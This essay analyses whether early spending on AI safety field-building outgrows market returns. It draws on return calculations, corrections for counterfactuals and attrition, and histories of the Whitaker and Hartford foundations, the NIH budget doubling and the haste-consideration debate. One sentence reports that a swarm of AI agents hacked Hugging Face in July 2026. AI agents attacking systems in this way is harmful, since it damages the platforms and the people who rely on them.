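# Whether early field-building spending compounds faster than invested capital

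## What is being compared, and how a rate of return is worked out

AI safety is a young field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and donors pay for much of it. A donor who wants a field like this to succeed has to choose both what to fund and when. One option is field-building, which is spending meant to enlarge or improve the field's people, organizations and norms. Some funders call this capacity-building, and in social movements it is usually called movement-building. The donor can also fund direct work on the problem itself, such as research or policy, or invest the money and give more later.

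Since about 2012, some donors and writers have argued that field-building should come first because the people it brings in attract more people and money, and the total grows faster than a portfolio of shares would. This argument compares two growth rates. Financial historians have 126 years of records for the rate on shares, but nobody has comparable records for field-building, and it is easy to get a very high estimate by leaving something out.

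### Three uses for the money

MATS, a research fellowship that trains people to work on AI safety, is a typical example of field-building. Its director, Ryan Kidd, says that it supports 100 fellows twice a year, that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organization or team in the field. Much of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Bergal (2026), a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

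Coefficient Giving also funds direct work. It helped start Redwood Research, a technical safety research nonprofit, and still funds it. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood was one of the two main groups OpenAI turned to after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The simplest example of investing is an index fund. A donor can hold one inside a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charities, which removes the temptation to keep the proceeds. Some AI safety donors have also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz and a nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures took part, according to EA Forum's *Anthropic*. Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to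 EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Investing in a start-up is not a clean example of waiting, though, because the money also helps build the company.

Field-building and direct work also overlap. Redwood hosts MATS fellows and has hired at least one of them, so a grant to Redwood pays for some training as well as research. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Bergal that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

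### The market yardstick

The benchmark for invested capital is the long-run return on shares after inflation, which economists call the real return. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, put it at 6.6% a year for US shares from 1900 to 2025, against 1.6% for long-term bonds and 0.5% for Treasury bills. Before inflation, shares returned 9.8% a year. The real return is the right comparison here because inflation doesn't affect a count of researchers.

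The American record probably overstates future returns. MacAskill (2019), in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, used a similar figure, about 7%, but thought future returns would almost certainly be lower because US shares did unusually well over the period and a century of data may miss rare catastrophic losses. Global shares have done worse lately, with a real return of 3.5% a year since the start of 2000, according to *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2025). The 2026 edition projects 4.2% for global shares over the coming decades, according to a report from its launch by Investment Officer, a trade publication.

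So 5% is a convenient round number, somewhat above what the Yearbook's compilers expect and well below what American investors got. It is also an average, and returns vary widely around it. US shares took more than ten years to regain their real value after the crash that began in January 1973, and fifteen and a half years after the 1929 crash. A donor who counts on 5% a year for a decade could therefore end the decade with less than they started with. Donors whose wealth is in AI companies face a different risk from those who hold the index. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI shares would at the same time shrink the budget for checking on AI.

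### From an amount to a yearly rate

At 5% a year, $1 million grows to $1 million × 1.05^10, or about $1.63 million, after ten years. (At 4.2% it grows to $1.51 million, and at 6.6% to $1.89 million.) So field-building beats investing at 5% only if $1 million spent on it brings in resources worth more than $1.63 million at the end of the ten years, in today's dollars.

The same sum run backwards gives the annual rate of return on a field-building grant:

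rate = (value brought in ÷ cost)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

A threefold gain over ten years comes to 3^(1/10) − 1, or 11.6% a year. The same gain over five years comes to 24.6% a year, and over twenty years to 5.6%, barely above the market's return.

The "value brought in" is hard to measure because most of it is people rather than money. One way to value a recruit is to estimate what a funder would willingly pay for that person's work and subtract what the work costs. If a new researcher's work is worth $300,000 a year to funders and costs them $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, the gain is $100,000 a year. Counting the whole $300,000 would credit the recruiter with the $200,000 that donors still have to provide.

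### Corrections before the comparison

Programmes usually report gross results, such as people trained, money pledged and organizations founded. Four corrections bring a gross figure closer to one a donor can compare with $1.63 million.

- The counterfactual share is the part of the result that would not have happened without the spending. Kidd's figure of 80% is no help with this, because some of those alumni would have found their way into AI safety anyway.
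- Attrition is the yearly loss of people from the field, or of their commitment to its aims.
- Quality matters because the hundredth recruit may do less valuable work than the tenth.
- Aims can differ. A person who trains on a safety grant and then works on making AI systems more powerful is a gain to somebody, but perhaps not to the donor.

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work*, the group estimates that an average pledger will give $100,000 over the life of the pledge. About $15,000 remains after discounts for time, for the effectiveness of the charities chosen and for what people would have given anyway. The discounts are this large even for money, which is much easier to count than influence or research.

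Attrition lowers the return even before those discounts are applied. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* found that only about 30% of pledgers were recording donations on its platform five years after they began. If the loss is steady, that is roughly 21% a year. Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so the true loss may be smaller, but surveys of those who had stopped recording found little evidence that most were still giving. Pledging money is a lighter commitment than a career, so a research field may keep more of its people. Still, attrition at that rate would offset most of the growth from even rapid recruitment. A field of 100 that recruits 30 people in a year and then loses 21% of the total ends the year with about 103.

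The corrections multiply, so several moderate ones can turn a high return into a low one. In an invented example, a $1 million programme appears to bring in $6 million of resources over ten years, a return of almost 20% a year. If half of that would have come anyway, $3 million is left. If 70% of the remainder is still there at the end of the decade, the total falls to $2.1 million. Subtracting a tenth for quality and then a fifth for people whose aims turn out to be different leaves $1.51 million. That is a return of 4.2% a year, less than the market would have returned.

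An evaluator who discounts future gains for time has already counted the delay against the programme, so a donor who then demands a 63% gain on top counts it twice. If the discount rate is close to the market return, the hurdle is $1 of discounted value for each $1 spent. The investor's $1.63 million also needs adjusting for what it can buy in ten years' time. MacAskill estimated that thirty years of investment multiplies a donation by only 4.3 at 5% a year, or about 7.5 at 7%, whereas the cost-effectiveness of the best available grants can change by far more than that, in either direction.

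### A multiplier is not yet compounding

A grant that triples its value has a multiplier of three, but whether it compounds depends on what happens to the gains. The table follows $1 million through four cases, in millions of today's dollars.

| | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at 5% throughout | 1.63 | 2.65 | 4.32 |
| Threefold gain, then no growth | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
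| Threefold gain, then shares at 5% | 3.00 | 4.89 | 7.96 |
| Threefold gain every ten years | 3.00 | 9.00 | 27.00 |

All three field-building cases show 11.6% a year for the first decade. Only the last one goes on at that rate, and it does so because someone puts everything gained back into field-building and gets the same result again. Where the gains are people who do direct work and recruit nobody, the growth stops, and the index fund overtakes them after about 22 years. (The work they do in the meantime is of course worth having. It just isn't growth in resources.)

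Bergal's own brief argument for capacity-building describes a multiplier in this sense. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work in the field for life nearly doubles the impact of one career. The gain compounds only if the friend also recruits people, who then recruit others.

A fixed multiplier does not determine whether it is better to give now or later. If the threefold opportunity will still be there in ten years, the donor can take it now and invest the proceeds, or invest first and take it then. Either way, the donor has $4.89 million in year 20. Giving now is better if the opportunity is going to shrink or disappear, or if the gains can be multiplied again in the meantime.

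MacAskill made a related objection to an older argument for giving early, that gifts to poor households earn a "social return" far above the stock market's. Studies had found yearly returns on cash transfers of 30% or more. But the households receive that return, and they are unlikely to reinvest it where it would do the most good. The benefits therefore spread out until they grow only as fast as the world economy, about 2.25% a year. MacAskill treated them as a fixed bonus on the donation that doesn't affect when to give.

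The exception was fundraising and movement growth, where a donor can in effect capture the return. MacAskill's example was Giving What We Can, which he had cofounded. A good part of the money it raised came back to it and paid for more fundraising. This works as an investment so long as the new donors share the old donor's values, or at least would give to similar charities. If each $1 spent on fundraising brings in $6, more than a sixth of the proceeds also has to go back into fundraising for the fundraising budget to grow.

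### Past growth and the next dollar

An investor of ordinary size can add another million to an index fund and expect the same return on it as on the first. Additional spending on field-building may earn a different return from earlier spending, so a field's past growth is a poor guide to what a new grant will do.

Suppose a field grows from 100 people to 125 in a year when donors spend $10 million on building it. This 25% growth can't be compared directly with a 5% market return, because it is measured against the number of people already in the field, and the donor needs to know what each dollar produced. If ten of the newcomers would have arrived anyway because AI was in the news, the $10 million brought in 15 people, at about $670,000 each. If the first $5 million brought in 12 of them and the rest only three, the later recruits cost nearly $1.7 million each. That last figure is closest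 to the marginal return, meaning what the next dollar yields, and it can't be calculated from the growth rate.

Returns tend to fall in this way because the keenest candidates come first, and because a field has a limited absorptive capacity, meaning it has only so many managers, mentors and grantmakers who can put money to good use in a given year. Returns can also rise, because a programme that has already paid for its staff and curriculum may be able to add twenty places cheaply.

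Giving What We Can's multiplier was 30 in its evaluation of 2020 to 2022 and 6 in its evaluation of 2023 to 2024. Yearly costs rose about two and a half times, while yearly pledge growth fell by about 40%. A naive comparison of the two averages implies that the extra spending did harm, which is hardly believable. The group blamed the one-off costs of becoming independent, slower growth in the wider effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with what they have), and diminishing returns on money it had deliberately put into growth. In the earlier evaluation, it warned that its marginal cost-effectiveness would be considerably lower than the average. In the later one, it expected both the marginal and average multipliers to stay at 5 or above. In *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, an outside evaluator, estimated what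 further funding would achieve in 2025 instead of averaging over past years.

The marginal return helps a donor with a large sum decide how much to spend on movement-building, not just whether to fund it. In *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, Sempere (2021) gives an example in which capital earns 6% a year and movement-building starts out at 10%, then yields less as spending rises. The movement should keep spending on movement-building until the return drops to just above 6%, and invest the rest. The amount this takes doesn't depend on the movement's wealth, so a poor movement would spend almost everything it has and might want to borrow, while a rich one would reach the limit with most of its capital left to invest.

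## Fields built with concentrated early money before AI safety

Donors have tried to build fields before, sometimes with hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough time has passed to judge some of the results. Two American foundations are useful to compare because they spent large sums on similar things. The Whitaker Foundation funded biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medicine, and the field boomed. The John A. Hartford Foundation funded geriatrics, the medical care of old people, but the United States has fewer certified geriatricians today than in 1996.

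### Whitaker and biomedical engineering

The Whitaker Foundation opened in 1976 with the fortune of Uncas Whitaker, who had built up the electronics company AMP. It deliberately spent all its capital and closed in 2006. It awarded $805 million, more than $710 million of it to biomedical engineering. It gave research grants to nearly 1,500 early-career academics, supported more than 400 graduate students and helped universities put up 13 buildings. By the time it closed, American universities had close to 75 biomedical engineering departments, almost three times as many as ten years earlier. Tripling in ten years means growing 11.6% a year, more than twice the 5% benchmark for shares.

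The foundation favoured departments over research centres because departments tend to last longer. It also encouraged universities to contribute their own money. Once a university had a department, it kept paying salaries and enrolling students, so a one-off grant could bring in income that outlasted the donor.

The count of departments overstates the growth, though. Peter Katona, the foundation's president, gave counts of degree programmes over a longer period in a foreword to the Biomedical Engineering Society's *Celebrating 35 years of Biomedical Engineering*. About 40 American programmes offered degrees in the subject in 1975, the year before the foundation opened. There were about 50 by 1990 and more than 100 by 2003. The number grew by 1.5% a year for fifteen years, then by about 5.5% a year. The two counts differ partly because some universities turned existing programmes, run by loose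 groups of staff, into full departments.

The field barely grew during the foundation's first fourteen years. Katona thought this was because the early promises about computers and mathematical models had been too bold and medical companies weren't yet hiring. The foundation's push for new departments came mostly in the 1990s, so the timing fits the view that this spending worked, but it also fits other explanations. Katona thought the boom came mainly from advances in biology, then from student interest, and said only that the foundation had "accelerated the process". A set of slides from the foundation's last years, *BME education after Whitaker*, lists the foundation as one of four reasons for the growth. I would normally trust a funder who plays down their own role, but Katona was also reassuring a field that was about to lose its main donor, which was a reason to understate the foundation's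 importance.

Biomedical engineering already had forty programmes in 1975. Its professional society dates from 1968 and grew out of work that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was already supporting. This history makes it hard to accept the claim in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence* that the foundation "essentially invented" the discipline.

If the foundation mainly sped up the field's growth, its counterfactual share should be measured in years rather than departments. Suppose the field would have reached its 2006 size in 2012 without Whitaker. The foundation then made the field larger for six years, which may well have been worth $710 million, but it did not permanently add fifty departments.

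The years after 2006 are a better test of compounding, because the founding donor had gone. The field kept growing. The United States had 75 accredited undergraduate programmes by the end of 2009, 92 by January 2015 and 118 by 2020, when Linsenmeier and Saterbak (2020), in *Fifty Years of Biomedical Engineering Undergraduate Education*, thought the number was reaching a plateau. (Accreditation comes at least four years after a programme starts, so some of the programmes accredited later began in Whitaker's time.) But over the fifteen years to about 2014, undergraduate numbers rose almost linearly, by about 1,600 students a year, and faculty numbers by about 67 a year, so growth slowed in percentage terms. Many programmes had to cap enrolment because they lacked teachers and space, so the slowdown was not due to a shortage of applicants.

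### Hartford and the shortage of geriatricians

Hartford's plan depended on people training other people. In 1983 its trustees approved a four-year budget of $7 million for ageing and health. By April 2015 the foundation had made 577 grants worth $473.7 million, according to an evaluation it commissioned, Isaacs/Jellinek's *Assessment of the Accomplishments and Impact* (2019). Training received 71% of the money, including $171.8 million for training doctors.

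In a 1977 survey, only 0.2% of American doctors, or about 715 people, named geriatrics as an area of emphasis. Medical schools had at most 200 academic geriatricians, and the foundation cited an estimate that they would need 2,000 by 1990. It first spent $2.5 million retraining 29 established academics at four leading medical schools, and 26 of them went on to spend much of their time teaching geriatrics. That was too slow, so from 1988 it paid for "centers of excellence" at medical schools to "produce the trainers of the geriatricians," as its programme director, Richard Sharpe, put it.

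This part of the plan worked. The centres cost $71.5 million, grew from 10 to 28 and supported 1,164 fellows and junior faculty, of whom 97% stayed in the field of ageing. Isaacs/Jellinek estimated that the centres alone met about half the national need for academic geriatricians projected for 1990. They also calculated a return of more than 15 to 1, based on the $1.1 billion in research grants that the people the centres supported later won.

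That last figure shows how much depends on the corrections. If the average dollar had about thirteen and a half years to work (half the life of the programme), a gain of 15.4 times is an annual rate of 22%. But these were able researchers at strong medical schools, and they would surely have won many grants anyway, for work on old people or on something else. If the centres were responsible for a tenth of the money, the gain falls to 1.54 times and the rate to about 3%, which is less than shares return. The evaluators accepted that some of the money would have come regardless, but made no estimate of how much. (There is also an error in the other direction. The $1.1 billion covers only the 29% of awardees who answered a survey, and the rest presumably won something.)

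The next step of the plan failed. The trainers taught around 55,500 students a year, by one estimate, but few of them became geriatricians. The number of certified geriatricians rose from 6,789 in 1992 to 11,184 in 1996, then fell to 8,734 in 2010 and to fewer than 7,300 by the time of the evaluation. Growth since 1992 averaged 13% a year when measured in 1996, but only 1.4% when measured in 2010. KFF Health News' *Who Will Care for Older Adults* more recently put the total at just over 7,400 and reported that 30% of the 411 training fellowships offered in 2022–23 went unfilled. The population aged 65 and over had grown by more than 60% since 2000.

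Some of this rise and fall comes from the certification rules. Doctors could not certify in geriatrics before 1988, so the early counts include many who were already treating old people and only had to take the new exam. From 1995, doctors had to complete a fellowship first. Some geriatricians dispute that there has been a decline, since the number of active certificates looks roughly stable over a recent eighteen-year period, but a stable number would still not be compounding growth.

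The main obstacle was pay. Geriatricians earn less than colleagues with less training, largely because of how Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pays for treatment. Teaching couldn't change this payment system, which also affected doctors in other specialties who had learned some geriatrics. Christopher Langston, a later programme director, said, "People learned to do stuff that the real world wouldn't let them do."

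Whitaker and Hartford used much the same methods, namely awards for young academics, fellowships, and grants to universities. Their results probably differed in large part because of the students' job prospects. Biomedical engineers could find work in a growing industry, whereas young doctors who chose geriatrics took a pay cut. A donor who expects recruits to attract more recruits therefore needs to know who will employ the second and third generations of recruits.

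Hartford did better where it changed the requirements for everybody than where it recruited specialists. It spent $14.8 million on a programme to bring geriatrics into surgery and other specialties, and in 2000 the American Board of Surgery made geriatrics part of its certification requirements. About 24,000 general surgeons have had to learn the material since then. In nursing, 92% of bachelor's programmes came to include geriatrics in at least one course. Nurses also now make up much of the geriatric workforce. America's Health Rankings counted 21,944 geriatric clinicians in 2023, including nurse practitioners, which was 1,600 more than the year before. The foundation's record on care for older people is therefore a good deal better than the number of geriatricians suggests, although a clinician who learns some geriatrics for an exam adds much less to that care than one who specialises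 in it.

Hartford also differed from Whitaker in keeping its capital invested. Its endowment grew from $129 million in 1980 to $616 million in 2000, or 8.1% a year before inflation, after paying for all its grants. The endowment fell by a third in a year during the 2008 crash, and new grants dropped from $47.7 million in 2007 to $14 million in 2009. Staying invested preserved the foundation's ability to give for decades, but it also meant that a fall in share prices could take away most of a field's new funding in two years.

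### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

Unlike either foundation, the US Congress spent fast enough to strain the whole supply of researchers. Between 1998 and 2003 it doubled the budget of the NIH, the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion, an increase of nearly 15% a year before inflation. Then the growth nearly stopped. Roughly three in ten applications for research grants had succeeded during the doubling, but by 2006 only about one in five did.

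In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen blamed the sharp acceleration and sudden stop in funding more than the size of the increase. Universities hired staff, built laboratories and took on more trainees while the budget was rising. Those trainees needed their own grants just as the budget levelled off, and young researchers suffered most. Freeman and Van Reenen argued for smaller, steadier increases.

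A level budget can feel like a cut after years of growth, because the agency is still paying for earlier grants. Suppose an agency awards grants that each pay out evenly over four years, and its budget has been growing at 15% a year. In a year when it spends $100 million, about $30 million goes to new grants and the rest to grants from the three years before. If the budget stays at $100 million the next year, the agency has only about $20 million for new grants, which is the amount freed up as the oldest grants end. New awards fall by a third even though total spending is still at its peak. More applicants would lower the odds of winning a grant further, and at the NIH applications had nearly doubled.

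In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014), Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner and colleagues argued that the deeper problem was American biomedical science's long-standing assumption that it would keep growing rapidly. A laboratory head trains many young scientists over a career, and each of them hopes to run a laboratory and train others. Advocates of early field-building count on the same process. The number of people can compound for as long as the money does, but by 2014 the NIH had at least 25% less to spend than in 2003, after adjusting for rising costs. The resulting competition was fierce, and Alberts and colleagues believed it was also pushing scientists towards safer projects.

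The doubling may still have been worthwhile. The NIH was still paying for more research in 2006 than in 1998, and a low success rate partly reflects how many people want to do the work. The NIH was also funding a huge, mature field, so its experience is weak evidence about whether a donor should start a small one. It is more useful as a warning about stopping. A donor who spends early and quickly has to expect someone else to cover much larger costs a few years later.

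Fast spending can also make researchers more expensive to hire. Austan Goolsbee (1998) examined this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, using survey data on the pay of American scientists and engineers. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists can't rise quickly, so a good part of any increase in government funding went into higher pay for people already doing research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such funding achieves might be 30% to 50% too high. If an estimated threefold gain over ten years were too high by that much, the true gain would be between 2 and 2.3 times, and the annual rate would fall from 11.6% to between 7% and 9%.

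I doubt the full discount applies to a young field. Goolsbee studied national spending, which can't easily draw on another pool of scientists. A field of a few hundred people can hire from neighbouring fields without raising pay much. Those fields then lose the people, and a donor who cares about their work should count the loss. The discount should grow as the field does, particularly if all its funders want the same few senior people.

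### Fields that sought publicity first

In 2016 and 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was looking for lessons it could apply to AI safety, which was still a small field. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser reviewed histories of other fields. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) reports that people had tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. The fields differed enormously in who paid for them and in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort.

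Two of the fields grew very slowly. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time of the study. Molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler promoted from the 1980s, is the idea of using tiny machines to build things atom by atom. When the US government began funding nanotechnology heavily in the early 2000s, it largely left Drexler out and backed more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

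Muehlhauser noticed that supporters of both ideas had gone to the general public before doing much technical work, and had dismissed scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists, specialists in freezing living tissue in one case and chemists in the other, were each field's most natural recruits. They resented the attention and worked to keep the newcomers out. By one account, the tissue specialists changed their society's bylaws to block people with ties to cryonics and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

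If that is right, early spending can have a negative return. Money spent on publicity attracts attention, which looks like growth, but it makes the most useful recruits harder to get for decades, and the harm from early norms would compound.

The evidence for it is thin, as Muehlhauser repeatedly warned. The account of the bylaws and the boycott comes from a cryonicist. Doubts about whether either technology could work might fully explain the slow growth, in which case better manners would have made little difference. Muehlhauser had studied only one field, bioethics, fairly thoroughly, and described his write-ups of the others as quicker and more impressionistic. He planned to spend less than ten hours on one of them, the conservative legal movement.

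### Survivors and missing comparisons

The larger problem with all these histories is selection, because a field that never got going is unlikely to have a good history, or any history. Muehlhauser found candidates partly in earlier collections of philanthropic case studies, then chose among them for their similarity to AI safety and the quality of the available sources. One of those collections was the casebook discussed in Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories*. Another was an almanac from Philanthropy Roundtable, the organization that credits Whitaker with inventing biomedical engineering.

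The failed projects we know about are mostly early stages of efforts that later succeeded. Conservative donors in the United States spent millions of dollars on a first generation of public-interest law firms, none of which came close to the later groups' record of important court victories. A critical report in 1980 persuaded several donors to change their approach. If the movement had not recovered, few people would have written about these early failures.

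Judging field-building only by the fields that succeeded could mislead a donor. Suppose ten funders each put $1 million into a different young field. After ten years, one field has brought in $10 million and the other nine have brought in $500,000 each. The successful field's history shows a return of 26% a year, but the average across all ten is $1.45 million, less than the $1.63 million that shares would have produced at 5% a year. The real proportion of successes is unknown because nobody has kept a list of the attempts.

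These accounts also often come from people with ties to the funders. Hartford commissioned its own evaluation, and its president co-wrote the paper that summarized the results in a health policy journal, as the John A. Hartford Foundation (2019) announced. Muehlhauser's main source on Hartford's spending was an interview with the foundation's former chairman, published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016). Hartford asked its evaluators for candour, and they were fairly candid. Still, neither an evaluator nor a former chairman can observe what would have happened without the grants.

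We can't observe how any of these fields would have developed without its donor. The closest thing to a control group comes from an evaluation of one Hartford programme, the Beeson awards for research on ageing. Evaluators compared 36 medical schools that had Beeson scholars with 34 similar schools that had none. They found that the scholars were more likely than holders of comparable federal awards to study conditions such as falls and cognitive impairment, and more likely to stay at the school where they had trained. This is decent evidence that the awards steered research towards old age, although the scholars had won a competition for people already committed to the subject. It doesn't show whether the awards made the field larger.

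Bioethics allows a rougher comparison, between countries. American foundations and public bodies spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and the new bioethicists took over medical ethics from doctors. In 1972 no American medical school that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84% of schools did. Relative to the money spent, this is the most impressive case, but the historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that Europe had the same troubling new technologies and doctors there kept control of the subject. In Baker's view, American doctors had stopped making authoritative statements about ethics, and the bioethicists took over that role. Muehlhauser thinks the funders sped this up a great deal but also "got lucky". A donor who made similar grants in a field where the existing authorities were still active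 should expect less.

Money also tends to arrive after a field has started growing. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative donor, became the largest funder of law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, only after the legal scholar Henry Manne had spent years building the field through seminars and fellowships. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other law schools felt pressure to start their own. A field could plausibly compound this way, but Olin also paid for many of the later programmes, so the spread still took donor money. The boom in biomedical engineering departments overlapped with the doubling of the NIH budget, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of the Whitaker Foundation's money from that of the much larger sums going into medical research.

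American environmentalism grew just as fast with far less help from large donors. Foundations gave many of the organizations their seed money, but the largest groups have relied mainly on individuals and small donors. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985, or 11.4% a year. That is almost exactly the growth rate of biomedical engineering departments in Whitaker's last decade, and it lasted more than twice as long.

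## Recruiting others first: the argument of 2012 and the reply that movements level off

Effective altruists began arguing in 2012 that a young movement should put recruiting ahead of almost any other work. Their own movement was still small, and Giving What We Can, one of its first organizations, welcomed its 300th member only in January 2013, according to the University of Oxford. The argument was about how people should spend their time, but others soon applied it to money. Bergal later made a similar argument about persuading an equally talented friend.

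### One recruit in two years

*The haste consideration* (Wage, 2012) compares two lives. In the first, someone does nothing for others for two years and then does as much good as possible for the rest of their life. In the second, the same person spends those two years persuading others, wins one recruit who is at least as effective and would not otherwise have tried to do good in this way, and then stops doing good altogether. The recruit does at least as much good as the person would have done in the first life, so the two years of recruiting are worth at least as much as all the years after them. Wage thought most people could win such a recruit in less than two years if they were strategic.

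Many people objected that the person in the first life might win ten recruits. Wage replied that an equally effective recruit would then do something at least as good as winning ten. This is true by definition, but it makes "equally effective" a very demanding standard. The recruit has to be equally good at recruiting despite starting two years later, when some of the easiest people to persuade have already joined.

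Wage also concluded that if the next two years could plausibly be worth more than the rest of a working life, then a career that begins with several years of study, and no good done in the meantime, has a major drawback.

The argument gives a rate of return if the recruiter carries on as well. Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, wrote it as:

(1 + r)^N = 2

Here N is the number of years it takes to win one equal, and r is the annual rate of return. With Wage's two years, r is 41%. It is 15% if winning a recruit takes five years, 7.2% if it takes ten, and 5% if it takes just over fourteen. By this formula, even a recruiter that slow keeps up with the stock market. But the formula leaves out attrition, which matters most when recruiting is slow. If 3% of members leave each year, the 7.2% return falls to about 4%.

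In *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later*, Hurford (2013) applied the idea to donations. In the example, a donor earns $50,000 a year and gives away 10%, and recruiting another lifelong donor who will do the same costs $10,000. If the donor invests the $5,000 a year at 5% for 70 years, the fund grows to about $3.2 million, enough to recruit 320 people. If the donor and every recruit instead spend the money on recruiting as it comes in, membership doubles every two years. After 70 years the movement would have 17 billion members, about twice the number of people alive.

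Hurford pointed out that this was impossible and that recruiting would probably hit diminishing returns soon, but still thought its growth rate was well above 5%. The gap between 320 members and 17 billion comes entirely from assuming that every recruit, including the last, costs $10,000. The example gives no evidence that recruiting would stay that cheap.

### Is it a pyramid scheme?

In a comment on Wage's post, which Tomasik quotes, Toby Ord, a philosopher who cofounded Giving What We Can, answered the objection that recruiting people to recruit more people resembles a pyramid scheme. In a pyramid scheme, each level takes money from the level below, and most people lose out because the population is finite. Nobody in a charitable movement takes a private benefit from the people they recruit. Ord compared such a movement to a growing company. Google's founders were right to spend some of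 their time hiring programmers instead of writing code, and then to hire people who could do the hiring.

That answers the charge of exploitation, but a movement whose members only recruited could still be honest and useless. Ord accepted this. He thought such a group wouldn't keep growing, even if it promised to start the real work later, and that it would persuade more people if it spent a large part of its time, "maybe half", on direct work. If winning a recruit takes two years of full-time effort and members spend half their time recruiting, membership doubles every four years instead of every two, and the annual return falls from 41% to 19%. The true figure would be higher if the direct work made recruiting easier, as Ord expected.

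Hurford raised the worry again in 2015 in *EA risks falling into a meta trap*. Hurford agreed with the case for recruiting but was nervous that the movement could become very good at expanding and not especially good at helping anyone. Todd (2015), in *Why we need more meta*, replied that readers were wrongly citing the post as a reason not to fund recruiting at all. Hurford had given reasons to be sceptical of recruiting groups, but had not argued that the movement needed fewer of them.

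A more practical difficulty is that organizations can't use money as soon as it arrives. Hurford had raised this in 2013, in *Practical limits to giving now and the haste consideration*. The groups to which Wage's argument applied best, such as Giving What We Can, needed six or seven staff in total. Hurford guessed that hiring them would cost less than $200,000 in the first year, and that the groups couldn't immediately spend much more. Even the $200,000 would sit in the bank for some months while they hired. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, still held more than $4 million from the year before. A donor gains nothing by rushing to give money that will sit unspent, and the money would probably earn more if the donor kept it until it was needed.

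Hurford also pointed out that anyone who believed in returns of 20% or more should take out the largest loan they could get and donate it, since most loans have much lower interest rates. One reader thought effective altruists should do this. Hurford was averse to the idea but found the aversion hard to justify, and suggested working out where it came from. One likely reason is that a borrower has to repay in cash, whereas most of the return on recruiting is other people's work and donations, which the borrower can't use to repay the loan.

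### What an early start gains if growth levels off

Tomasik's main objection was that growth eventually stops. The essay describes a movement, or an economy, that grows roughly logistically. Its size in successive periods is 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and then 50 for each of the last fifteen periods. Someone who saw only the first five periods would think it nearly doubles each time. The total over all 23 periods is 884. If the movement starts one period further along, it loses the 1 at the beginning and gains another 50 at the end, so the total is 933. That is a gain of 5.5%, compared with the 100% that the early growth seemed to suggest.

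The gain is small because the movement ends up the same size with or without the early campaigning. In one of Tomasik's examples, if everyone would eventually have become vegetarian anyway, a year of early campaigning ends meat-eating sooner but doesn't permanently multiply the number of vegetarians.

The 5.5% is a share of all the work the movement ever does, but a donor needs to know how much work each extra recruit adds. In the same series, one extra person in the first period moves the whole curve forward by a period, which adds 49 units of work, where a unit is one person's work for one period. One extra person in the second period, when the movement is growing by two, moves the curve forward by only half a period. The table continues the calculation for later periods.

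| Size when one extra person joins | Growth over the next period | Units of work gained in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 14 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 36 | 10 | 1.4 |

A recruit in the first period is worth twice as much as one in the second and eight times as much as one in the fourth. Levelling off therefore limits how much a movement can gain from an early start, but early recruits are still worth more than late ones. While the movement is growing, the value of an extra recruit falls at about the movement's growth rate. If recruits always cost the same, a donor should recruit now as long as that rate is above the market return, and the case for hurrying weakens as growth slows. This assumes that the members themselves cause the growth.

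Tomasik's second check was to apply the haste argument to the past. If an activist movement had grown by 50% a year from 1975, a year of one person's work in 1975 would have been worth 58 person-years in 1985 and more than 190,000 in 2005. Tomasik found it hard to believe that one activist of the 1970s mattered as much as almost 200,000 activists a generation later. Even Peter Singer, who helped found the modern animal-rights movement, probably only made it somewhat larger or brought it forward by a few years.

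The number is absurd mainly because no ordinary movement grows by 50% a year for thirty years. At that rate, a movement with 100 activists in 1975 would have had 19 million by 2005. The Sierra Club's membership grew fifteenfold between 1960 and 1985, so by the same reasoning, a member's work in 1960 was worth at most about fifteen times as much as a member's work in 1985. That ratio is much easier to believe, and still amounts to about 11% a year.

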